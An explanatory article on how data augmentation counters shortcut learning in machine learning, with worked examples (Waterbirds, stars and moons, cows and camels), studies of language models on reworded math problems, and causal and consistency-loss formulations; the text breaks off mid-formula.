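# Data augmentation and shortcut learning: why varied training examples help models generalise

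## Shortcuts, generalisation and data augmentation explained

Data augmentation means training a machine learning model on altered versions of its examples, with changes meant to keep the correct answer the same. For example, a training set might include a photograph of a cow along with mirrored, cropped or slightly darkened copies, all labelled "cow". Engineers have used the technique since the early days of neural networks, mostly to get more out of small datasets.

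Data augmentation is also relevant to a different problem, shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a model can score well by detecting grass, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach. The core feature is the one the designers wanted the model to use, here the animal itself.

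### Examples, labels, losses and tests

A training example is one input, such as a photograph or a sentence. Its label is the answer the designers want for it. A model is a formula with many adjustable parameters that turns an input into an answer, usually a probability for each possible label. The loss is a number that measures how far off that answer is. For classification, the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. On a picture of a cow, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gives "cow" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives "cow" a probability of 0.1.

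Training typically starts from random parameters and adjusts them step by step to bring down the average loss over all $n$ examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, $f$ the model and $\ell$ the loss. The textbook name for this is empirical risk minimisation. "Ordinary training" will do.

The loss doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that has to separate waterbirds from landbirds. The model receives pictures and labels but no information about what makes a bird one or the other, so it can use any feature that lowers the loss.

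Engineers test a model on examples it has not seen to find out whether it has learned something general. They usually split the available data at random into a training set and a test set. This is an in-distribution test, because both sets come from the same source and share the same regularities. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data. A model can do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. A random split could not have exposed this, because the same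 hospitals would have appeared in both sets.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues used a toy problem to isolate shortcut learning. They trained a small network with three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between position and category, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to rely on position rather than shape.

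At least three rules solve the original problem. One uses shape, another uses location, and a third counts white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller than the stars. All three give the right answers on both the training pictures and an in-distribution test, so neither set can show which rule the network uses. People looking at the pictures assume they should go by shape, but nothing in the data specifies that.

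Geirhos and colleagues build on this example to sort decision rules into four levels, each a subset of the one before: all possible rules, rules that fit the training data, rules that also pass an in-distribution test, and the intended rule, which also passes out-of-distribution tests. The table shows these levels for the stars and moons, with a lookup of memorised pictures as the example of overfitting.

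| Rule for answering "star" | Training pictures | New pictures, same arrangement | New pictures, positions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a white pixel somewhere | fails | fails | fails |
| The picture matches a memorised star picture | passes | fails | fails |
| The object is top right or bottom left | passes | passes | fails |
| The object has the shape of a star | passes | passes | passes |

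The table omits the pixel-counting rule because it would still work when positions are shuffled. That rule would fail on a test that randomised object sizes, whereas the location rule would pass that test and fail when positions are shuffled. An out-of-distribution test therefore exposes only the shortcuts it breaks, and a model that passes one test may still fail another.

### Overfitting is a different failure

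The second and third rows of the table are easy to confuse because both describe a model that does well in training but poorly later. In overfitting, the model has learned peculiarities of its particular training examples, so it does poorly on new examples of the same kind. A model that has learned a shortcut still does well on those new examples, because it relies on a real regularity that holds across the whole source of the data. It does poorly on data from other sources where that regularity doesn't hold.

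Overfitting and shortcut learning therefore need different remedies. More data from the same source helps against overfitting, because the peculiarities of single examples then have less influence on the model. It does little against a shortcut, because the cows in the new images also stand on grass. Geirhos and colleagues note that shortcut opportunities do not disappear even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

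People usually recommend data augmentation as a cure for overfitting. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes its core idea as artificially enlarging the training set with modified copies of existing data. The survey's historical examples fit this description. The developers of LeNet, an early image network, added nine times as many distorted images to show that a larger training set lowers test error, and the developers of AlexNet cut patches out of images and altered their colours to reduce overfitting. If augmentation only added more data, there would be little reason to expect it to affect shortcuts. However, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which surveys the shortcut problem under another name, says the goal of augmentation is to reduce the impact of accidental correlations in the original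 data. This claim is separate from the claim that augmentation reduces overfitting, and it needs its own evidence.

### Measuring shortcut use: Waterbirds

The standard test bed is Waterbirds, a dataset introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it from two existing collections by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

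Bird type and background together define four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. Sagawa and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet50, a widely used image network, and trained it on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, without augmentation. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

Such a gap can barely affect an average. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training set, so a model that got every one of them wrong would lose only about 1.2 points in a test with the same proportions. To have enough rare cases to measure, the researchers split each bird type equally between the two backgrounds in the test set. They then weighted the average back to the training proportions, so the 97.3% is in effect the in-distribution score.

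Overfitting and shortcut learning are hard to separate neatly in this experiment. The network classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds in the rare group, but it did poorly on new pictures of that kind. Steinmann and colleagues suggest that a very large model may memorise the examples that lack the shortcut instead of learning the core feature. If so, the network used the background for most of the data and overfitted the exceptions.

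Standard remedies for overfitting made the problem worse under ordinary training. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large parameter values, which prevents a perfect fit to the training data, average accuracy stayed high at 95.7% but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. With less capacity to fit the exceptions, the network got most of them wrong even in training. The same penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% once they changed the objective from the average loss to the loss of the worst group. However, that method requires someone to record the background as well as the bird for every training picture.

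Waterbirds can still be difficult for newer models. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports 75.3% average and 47.2% worst-group accuracy for a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, used without any training on Waterbirds. The low average suggests that some of the errors may come from difficulty with the bird categories themselves, but a worst-group accuracy below the 50% expected from random guessing suggests that the background also plays a part. The dataset also contains labelling errors. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a "Corrected Waterbirds" with repaired labels, so differences of one or two percentage points between methods on the original deserve little weight.

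### A case from cancer pathology

Waterbirds was deliberately constructed, but "Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images" (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2026) examines models being developed for medical use. These models use microscope images of tumour tissue to predict biomarkers, molecular properties such as a mutation in a particular gene, which doctors use to choose a treatment. The researchers analysed samples from 8,221 patients, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). The samples came from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers (University of Warwick, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, March 2026).

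The statement's main example is BRAF, a gene whose mutations play a part in some cancers. BRAF mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a different abnormality of the tumour's DNA. A model can learn to predict the mutation from a combination of cues that includes signs of MSI, and it will be right as long as the two occur together. To check for this, the researchers measured accuracy within subgroups, such as MSI-positive tumours or high-grade breast cancers. Accuracy fell substantially in these subgroups, where the suspected shortcut is the same for every patient and so can't help the model tell cases apart.

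They also compared the models with a very simple predictor, the tumour grade, which pathologists already assign by looking at the tissue. For certain tasks, grade alone reached about 75% accuracy, and the deep learning systems reached just over 80%. The difference shows that the images contain useful information beyond the grade, but this information could come from other features correlated with the biomarker rather than from the biomarker itself.

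Better sampling would not remove this shortcut, because the link between BRAF and MSI exists in the world and would still appear in a larger, more careful collection of tumours. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish such correlations, like the one between ducks and water, from those that data collection introduces, as when every waterbird picture in a dataset happens to carry a photographer's signature.

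### What augmentation alters

An augmented example is an edited input with the old label attached. Wang and colleagues write the basic form as

$$\tilde{x} = x_i + \epsilon(x_i), \qquad \tilde{y} = y_i,$$

where $\epsilon$ stands for some perturbation of the example $x_i$. The second equation carries the assumption on which everything rests, that the edit is label-preserving and leaves the correct answer unchanged.

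An image can be mirrored, cropped or recoloured, and a mirrored gull is still a waterbird. Text can be reworded, so a film review that reads "The plot was dull and I left early" can become "The story was boring and I left early", and the label "negative" still fits. When a simulated robot arm practises picking up a block, programmers can change the table colour, surface texture and lighting for every attempt, while the movement that picks up the block stays the same. Geirhos and colleagues report that this kind of variation helps a lot with a common problem, in which robots trained in simulation adapt to its details and then fail on real hardware.

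Whether an edit preserves the label depends on the task. A mirrored photo of a gull is still correctly labelled, but a mirrored "b" becomes a "d". Swapping the background in a Waterbirds image would make the label wrong if the task were to classify habitats, because the background would then be the core feature. Wang and colleagues also use the term augmentation for methods that do more than edit one example and keep its label. These include blending two examples and their labels in the same proportion, and drawing new examples from a generative model.

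None of the three edits adds a new fact about what the designers care about. If Geirhos and colleagues had added copies of their training pictures with the stars and moons moved to random places, the copies would have contained no new information about the shape of a star. The shape rule also already fitted the originals perfectly. Why, then, would varying irrelevant details change which rule the network learns? People often answer by comparing the network to a student who practises for an exam on varied questions.

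## The analogy with exam practice and its limits

A student preparing for an exam works through past papers and checks their work against an answer key. In the analogy, the past papers are the training data and the key supplies the labels. The questions' wording, names and order are possible shortcuts, and the method the course teaches is the core feature. Reworded questions correspond to augmented examples. An exam drawn from the same pool as the past papers is an in-distribution test, and one written by an unfamiliar examiner is an out-of-distribution test.

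### One question and the rules that answer it

Suppose a past paper contains this question: "A train leaves Ashford at 60 km/h and travels for 3 hours. How far does it go?" The options are (a) 120 km, (b) 180 km and (c) 240 km, and the correct answer is (b). The course is meant to teach how speed, time and distance are related, but students can also get the mark by using any of several cruder rules. The table shows how successive changes to the question make these rules fail.

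| Change to the question | Rule that now fails | Rule that still works |
|---|---|---|
| The options appear in another order | "The answer is (b)" | "The Ashford train goes 180 km" |
| Ashford becomes Milltown | "The Ashford train goes 180 km" | "60 and 3 give 180" |
| 60 km/h becomes 80 km/h | "60 and 3 give 180" | "Multiply the first two numbers" |
| The train now "has 8 carriages and leaves Milltown at 80 km/h" | "Multiply the first two numbers" | "In train questions, multiply speed by time" |
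| The question gives speed and distance and asks for the time | "In train questions, multiply speed by time" | none of the rules above |

Some changes to a question look substantial but don't stop a shortcut from working. Rewording a problem as "A train travels for 3 hours at 60 km/h" reverses the order of the two numbers, but a student who just multiplies them still gets 180.

The rules also fail in different ways. A student who has memorised "(b)" has overfitted and will do badly on any new paper, while one who multiplies the first two numbers has learned a shortcut and will do well on new papers as long as the examiner keeps to the old pattern.

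New names and an irrelevant carriage count leave the distance at 180 km, so these edits are label-preserving. A new speed changes the distance to 240 km, so someone has to correct the answer key, but the method stays the same. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses this kind of edit as a diagnostic. When exactly one number changes, a model that relies on memory may repeat the old answer, while a model that works the problem out should give a new one. *Beyond Compression* (2026) tests each of 100 competition problems in three paraphrases, three renumbered versions and translations into five languages, to separate the ability to solve one wording from the ability to solve that class of problem.

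### Alice, Bob and surface learning

Geirhos and colleagues make the comparison with two invented students. Alice loves history and has spent weeks reading about Hannibal. Bob memorised a whole chapter the night before the exam. The exam asks how many elephants Hannibal had in his army, with 19, 34 and 40 as the options, and Bob does better than Alice. Education researchers call Bob's approach surface learning, which reproduces material without much understanding and succeeds only under narrow test conditions. According to research that Geirhos and colleagues cite, surface learning improves scores on typical multiple-choice exams, so grades alone would rank Bob above Alice.

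The same research suggests replacing multiple-choice questions with essays. Surface learning usually fails on essay questions, and students who expect them tend to study more as Alice does. This remedy changes the exam rather than the practice, and it works because students hear about the exam and adjust. A network's test score, however, has no effect on its parameters. A harder test can expose a shortcut, but engineers who retrain on the same data with the same loss should expect the same shortcut. The essay finding therefore supports better tests, while the case for augmentation needs experiments in which everyone takes the same exam after different kinds of practice.

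### Varied practice in people

Psychologists have run many such experiments. *How variability shapes learning and generalization* (Raviv, Lupyan and Green, 2022) reviewed them and concluded that more variable input tends to make early learning harder but eventually produces more general and robust performance. *The role of variability* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2022) counts over 150 studies, in areas including language acquisition, motor learning, face recognition and education. Researchers in different fields had repeatedly rediscovered the effect and given it new names, such as "contextual diversity" and "desirable difficulties".

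Raviv has also drawn the parallel with data augmentation directly, in a figure published by Newswise that shows how engineers rotate, recolour and partly mask a picture of a fox. According to the caption, this variation helps a network identify foxes but slows its initial learning, and people show a similar pattern because variation highlights which features of a category are relevant.

Varied practice lowers performance at first, so the timing of a comparison matters. A test after the first week could favour students with uniform practice even if the others would later overtake them. The delayed benefit may also put people off varied practice. Kremer, Gray-Lobe and colleagues (2023), in *A Year of Desirable Difficulties*, note that learners and teachers tend to prefer easier methods, whose benefits they can see at once.

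Varied practice may also help partly because it is more likely to include something close to the test. Gorman and Goldstone (2022), in *An instance-based model account of the benefits of varied practice*, point out that much of the research has not allowed for differences in how similar the practice was to the test. Someone who has practised throwing from three distances is more likely to have practised near the test distance than someone who has practised from one, and may do better for that reason alone, without having learned anything more general. The same may be true of a model trained on augmented examples that happen to resemble the test data.

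In mathematics teaching, interleaved practice mixes different kinds of problem instead of grouping them in blocks. Rohrer, Dedrick, Hartwig and Cheung (2020) tested it with 787 students in 54 seventh-grade classes in Florida. According to *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, a summary by the trial's funder, the Institute of Education Sciences, the researchers randomly assigned each class to mostly interleaved or mostly blocked practice. Both groups worked through the same problems over about four months, and only the order differed. A month after a final review, all the students took an unannounced test. The interleaved group averaged 61% and the blocked group 38%, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations (d = 0.83). The institute's What Works Clearinghouse judged in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2020) that the trial met its standards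 without reservations.

Blocked practice contains a shortcut in the sense used here. In a set of ten parabola problems, a student can use nearly the same strategy each time without asking what the problem calls for. A problem's position on the worksheet predicts the method, but in a mixed exam it doesn't. Interleaving breaks that link without changing the problems. But it also spreads problems of one kind over a longer period, and spaced practice is known to help memory. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from breaking the link and how much came from the spacing.

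Later trials have found smaller or less durable effects. Matlen's *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* reports preliminary results from a replication with 813 students in 51 classes across eight US school districts. On a test four weeks after the last assignment, the interleaved group was ahead by 0.18 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. Kremer and colleagues randomly assigned 62 primary schools in Nigeria to interleaved or blocked practice for a full year. Interleaving raised scores on end-of-term tests by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly among weaker students. On a cumulative test at the end of the year, the difference was 0.03 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero, although the researchers cannot rule out a moderate benefit. They suggest that the frequent tests and reviews in ordinary schooling may let the blocked group catch up. Interleaving probably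 helps in mathematics, but 0.83 standard deviations looks like the high end of what schools should expect.

### Old questions in new forms for language models

Researchers have also tested language models on new exam questions. Much of this work starts from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems that may have been in many models' training data. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new problems that resembled the old ones in human success rate, number of steps and size of answer. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, according to *Excess Separability* (2026), while the leading model families showed little or no gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports the larger drops in certain versions of Phi and Mistral. Models that gave GSM8K's own text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, which is consistent with memorisation.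 *Excess Separability* cautions that the new problems might also be harder in a way the matching did not account for.

GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, turned GSM8K problems into templates that researchers could fill with new names and numbers. Golsefid (2026) recounts in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* that adding a single clause that seemed relevant but wasn't, like the carriage count in the train question, cut accuracy by up to 65%.

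Simple substitutions affect some newer models much less. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 96.8% on GSM-Symbolic and 94.3% on a version with an extra clause that the solution needs. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7% on the standard version and 85.5% on the longer one. The higher score on the harder questions is odd, and may reflect the test set-up rather than the mathematics. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) tested two GPT-6 Luna models on the first change in the train table, reordering multiple-choice options. Accuracy moved by about 2 points, up for one model and down for the other, so neither can have relied much on memorised answer letters.

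Deeper changes to the questions still lower scores. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) kept the numbers and the calculation but rewrote the story, for example by changing a spreading plague to a spreading rumour. The table shows GPT-5's results at medium reasoning effort, relative to its results on the original GSM8K questions.

| Version of the questions | Change in accuracy, in points |
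|---|---|
| Paraphrased | −0.1 |
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | −1.3 |
| New story, same numbers | −2.6 |
| New names and numbers, then a new story | −7.6 |

All 14 model settings in the study did worse on the rewritten stories, but part of the drop comes from how Singh and colleagues selected the questions. They discarded many of the variants that three other models had all answered correctly, so the remaining questions were harder than a random sample of rewrites.

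In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested how models reason about unfamiliar facts. They took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions about each. They then replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, ten times over, while keeping the structure of the text and the reasoning the same. All nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details. The largest drop was 15.7 points, for one model on one type of question.

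Familiar names seem to make a passage easier for a model to process in general. If the models had instead been reciting stored facts without reading the text, their wrong answers about the invented versions should often have been the real-world answers, but Tighidet and colleagues found that they rarely were. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, also lost 7.0 points both on questions that only required finding a stated fact and on those that required reasoning. Bob's rote learning is therefore a poor analogy for this weakness.

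Medical exam questions show a similar effect of familiarity. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models scored 7.4 points higher on multiple-choice questions they could reconstruct from memory than on those they could not. The gap was 14.5 points when the researchers withheld the options. The two groups contained different questions, so the familiar ones may also have been easier.

Even plain rewording can affect how well smaller models do, though the most striking figures can overstate the effect. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on about 20 rewordings of each problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 answered 93.4% of GSM8K questions correctly in the original wording, but only 38.2% correctly in every wording. Much of that fall comes from requiring every answer to be right. A model with an independent 95% chance of success on each of 20 versions would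 get all of them right only 36% of the time.

All of these studies vary the exam rather than the practice, so they can show that a finished model depends on familiar features, but not whether more varied training would have reduced that dependence. The same tools can also produce training examples. *ReverseMath* (2026) makes a new problem by hiding one number in an old one and supplying the old answer, as in the last row of the train table, and proposes using the results for both testing and training. Anyone who does both has to keep the two sets separate, because exam questions are no longer unfamiliar once a model has practised on near-copies of them. Safety tests of AI assistants face the same problem.

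### Differences between a student and a network

A student who notices that the answer to every question about trains so far was (b) will still not conclude that speed problems are about the letter b, because the teacher, the textbook and the course title all make the subject clear. A network trained from scratch on labelled examples has no such guidance, as the example of the stars and moons showed. Augmentation therefore also has to convey which features are part of the subject, which varied practice doesn't have to do for a student. Language models that receive written instructions are a partial exception, since the instructions can include a description of the task.

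The analogy also leaves out the work of writing the varied questions. The writer must already know which changes leave the answer intact, and it is easy to get this wrong. "Half an hour" can replace "30 minutes", but "72 hours" can't replace "8 days", which Thakur and colleagues give as an example of an error their automatic checker has to catch. Tighidet and colleagues had to write rules for each passage, for example that the injured and the dead must still add up to the total number of casualties, and that events must stay in chronological order. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, draft the material, and 15 people checked it. Almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed human correction, and the whole process took about 200 hours for 100 passages. A teacher who understands speed and distance can do this kind of checking with little effort. For a task that nobody fully understands,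 such as predicting a mutation from a tissue image, it may be unclear which changes leave the answer intact.

Practice that varies in one respect does not protect against a different kind of trick. A student who has seen the train question with a hundred different towns and speeds can still multiply the first two numbers every time, and will be caught out by the 8 carriages. Similarly, a model can still rely on shortcuts that an augmentation leaves unvaried. Golsefid's tests of language models show how specific this kind of robustness can be. She expanded 100 grade-school problems into 4,473 tests, with changes ranging from paraphrases and misspellings to irrelevant sentences and conflicting instructions. She gave them to o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini. The stronger models did well on paraphrases, but under conflicting instructions every model fell below 80% of its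 own normal accuracy. GPT-4o mini also did badly on added context that had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models are no longer current, and Golsefid did not control how they had been trained, so we cannot tell from her results which kinds of training would have helped.

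## How varying an irrelevant feature removes its predictive value

Augmentation can make a shortcut less predictive of the label in the training data while leaving the core feature as predictive as before. We can work this out by hand in an example with one shortcut and one core feature.

### Two imperfect clues

Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels using two clues in each photograph. The animal's outline, which is the core feature, looks like the right animal in 90% of pictures and the wrong one in the rest, perhaps because something blocks the view. The background, which is the shortcut, matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of pictures. Half the pictures show cows. For each animal, misleading outlines are equally common on grass and on sand, so the two clues are independent given the label. A training set of 1,000 pictures then contains roughly these numbers.

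| Outline | Background | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 855 |
| wrong | right | 95 |
| right | wrong | 45 |
| wrong | wrong | 5 |

The clues conflict in 140 pictures, and the background predicts the correct label in 95 of them. A model trained only to minimise training loss should therefore rely on the background when the clues conflict.

Logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability, does exactly this. Let $c$ be the outline and $s$ the background, each coded as $+1$ for "cow" and $-1$ for "camel". The model is

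$$P(\text{cow}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_c c + w_s s)}}.$$

With unlimited data, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when each weight equals the log-odds of its feature, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is how often the feature agrees with the label. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves this for any number of shortcuts, provided all the features are independent given the label. Here the outline gets a weight of $\ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20$ and the background gets $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$.

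Because 2.94 is larger than 2.20, the background always determines the model's prediction, and the outline affects only the model's confidence. The model is right 95% of the time under training conditions, but only 5% of the time if the shortcut reverses, so that 95% of cows stand on sand and 95% of camels on grass.

### The augmented objective

Augmentation replaces the loss on each example with its average over edited versions of that example, so the quantity to minimise becomes

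$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\ell\big(f(t(x_i)),\,y_i\big)\Big].$$

The symbols from the formula for ordinary training keep their meaning. The new symbol $t$ is a single edit, such as "put the animal on sand", and $T$ is the probability distribution from which the engineers draw edits, which can include leaving the picture unchanged. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. The label $y_i$ stays the same for every edit, so the formula assumes that all edits are label-preserving.

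Engineers don't have to compute this average exactly. Training usually uses small random batches of data, and they can apply a new randomly chosen edit to each example every time it comes up. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) shows that the resulting parameter updates are, on average, the ones that would lower the augmented objective.

Suppose now that, with probability $q$, an edit replaces the background with grass or sand according to a coin toss. Half of the replacements match the animal by luck, so the background agrees with the label in a proportion

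$$0.95(1-q) + 0.5q = 0.95 - 0.45q$$

of the examples. The outline still agrees in 90% of them and keeps its weight of 2.20.

| Share of examples randomised ($q$) | Background agrees with label | Weight of background | Accuracy, training conditions | Accuracy, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 2.94 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 92.75% | 2.55 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 83.75% | 1.64 | 90% | 90% |
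| 0.50 | 72.5% | 0.97 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 90% | 90% |

The two weights are equal at $q = 0.05/0.45$, or about 0.11. Whenever the background and outline conflict, the model predicts from the background if $q$ is below that value and from the outline if $q$ is above it. Accuracy therefore jumps at that value, although the background's weight falls gradually.

That weight reaches zero only when every example has a randomised background. Keeping each original and adding one randomised copy gives $q = 0.5$. The model then follows the outline, but it gives a cow-shaped animal a 96% probability of being a cow on grass and 77% on sand. If the outline were right only 70% of the time, its weight would be 0.85, below the background's 0.97. One copy would then be too few, and the engineers would have to randomise more than 56% of the examples for the model to follow the outline.

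Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, tested a closely similar example on a neural network. Their dataset, Coloured MNIST, contains handwritten digits in two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that classifies perfectly by shape scores 75%. The digits are red or green, and the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. After ordinary training, the network scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. When Ilse and colleagues randomly changed the digits' hue and position during training, it scored 72.1% on the training data and 74.1% on the test data, close to the 75% achievable from shape alone.

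### The price in training conditions

In the cow example, augmentation lowers accuracy under training conditions by five points. The model now misclassifies the 95 pictures in which only the background indicated the correct label and correctly classifies the 45 in which only the outline did, a net loss of 50 in 1,000. The network trained on Coloured MNIST lost about 15 points of accuracy on its training data.

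Whether augmentation is worthwhile depends on where people will use the model. If the background there matches the animal in a proportion $r$ of pictures, a model that follows the background has an accuracy of $r$, and one that follows the outline has an accuracy of 90%. Augmentation improves accuracy only if $r$ is below 0.9. Engineers who choose between the two models with an in-distribution test will pick the one that relies on the shortcut. If the core feature is perfectly reliable, like the shapes of the stars and moons, augmentation doesn't reduce in-distribution accuracy, because the shortcut adds nothing.

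This drawback also distinguishes the effect of augmentation on shortcuts from its better-known effect on overfitting. Chen and colleagues assume that an edit leaves the distribution of the data approximately unchanged. Mirroring fits this assumption, since a cow facing left is about as likely as a cow facing right. They prove that averaging over such edits reduces variance, so the result depends less on which examples are in the training set. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, split the variance of the estimated loss into one part due to differences between versions of the same example and another due to differences between examples. Averaging over all the versions eliminates the first part.

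Randomising the background breaks that assumption by raising the share of cows shown on sand from 5% to 50%. In the theory of Chen and colleagues, a mismatch between original and edited data introduces bias, which can outweigh the gain from lower variance. The mismatch can therefore reduce accuracy on new data like the training set, but the edit creates it deliberately to help the model withstand a change in background.

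### The consistency loss

Engineers can also penalise a model directly for giving different outputs on two versions of one example. With such a consistency loss, the objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[D\big(f(x_i),\,f(t(x_i))\big)\Big]\Big),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, apply the penalty to a network's internal representations as well as to final outputs. Since $D$ involves no label, engineers can also compute it on pictures that nobody has labelled.

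In the cow example, moving an animal from sand to grass changes the weighted sum by $2w_s$, whatever the outline, so the penalty is zero only if the background has no weight. The loss on the original pictures is lowest at a background weight of 2.94, so training on both terms gives a weight between zero and 2.94 that depends on $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, the background's weight approaches zero and the outline's stays at 2.20. The augmented objective with full randomisation gives the same weights because it makes the background useless for prediction, whereas the consistency loss leaves the background predictive but penalises the model for using it.

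Yang and colleagues compare the two approaches for linear regression with $d$ features, $N$ examples and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. They assume that the edits preserve the label and alter the data along $d_{\text{aug}}$ independent directions. With an unlimited penalty, the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is

$$\frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N}.$$

Plain training on the same augmented examples gives an error of $(d-d_{\text{aug}}+d')\,\sigma^2/N$, where $d'$ lies between 0 and $d_{\text{aug}}$ and depends on the edits. One simulation used 30 features, 50 examples and a noise variance of 1. The edits doubled some features and reversed the sign of others. With 25 features altered, the formulas give an error of 0.10 for the consistency loss and between 0.10 and 0.60 for plain training.

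The penalty helps because the model no longer has to estimate weights for the altered features. In this simulation, those features had no systematic connection with the answer, so the result concerns accidental patterns in small samples. It does not show that a consistency loss is better against a shortcut that persists in unlimited data. Yang and colleagues also find that the penalty must stay finite when some edits change the correct answer.

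### An edit as an imitation of an experiment

Ilse and colleagues explain augmentation in causal terms. In their account of the cows and camels, the animal and the landscape have a hidden common cause, such as the country where someone took the picture. A photographer in Switzerland is more likely to come across a cow and also more likely to come across a green pasture. An experimenter could break this connection by choosing the landscape without regard to the country. In the notation of causal inference,

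$$P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(d)) = P(y),$$

where $y$ is the animal, $d$ the landscape, and $\mathrm{do}(d)$ means that someone sets the landscape instead of observing it. The landscape then carries no information about the animal. Carrying out the experiment would mean taking cows to the desert, so the engineer edits the photographs instead.

For the imitation to work, editing a finished picture must give the same result as changing the landscape before taking it. Ilse and colleagues write this as

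$$\mathrm{aug}\big(g(h_d,h_y)\big) = g\big(\mathrm{do}(h_d),\,h_y\big),$$

where $h_d$ stands for the features that come from the landscape, such as its colours, $h_y$ for those that come from the label, such as the animal's shape, and $g$ for the process that combines them into a picture. Pasting a cow onto a beach meets the condition roughly, though the light on the cow may still be that of a pasture.

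The argument assumes that the edits vary everything that comes from the landscape and nothing that comes from the label. Ilse and colleagues could ensure this in a simulation with five core and five shortcut features. When all five shortcut features had heavy random noise added, a linear regression on all ten features did as well as one on the core features alone. They acknowledge that users of real data usually can't check the assumption.

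An edit can preserve the label and still remove useful information. Ilse and colleagues trained a network to recognise dogs, people and other subjects across photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. On styles absent from training, it averaged 74.9% accuracy when trained with random colour changes, but 58.8% when trained with every edit on their list at once. They attribute part of the loss to random rotation. Rotating a picture of a dog doesn't change its label, but dogs and people are usually upright, so orientation helps to identify them. Training on edited images reduces the network's reliance on whatever the edits randomise, whether or not it is a shortcut.

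### What invariance guarantees

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the aim of such edits precisely. Let $Z$ be the thing that should not matter, here the background, and let $X(z)$ be the picture as it would have been if the background had been $z$ and everything else the same. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

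$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

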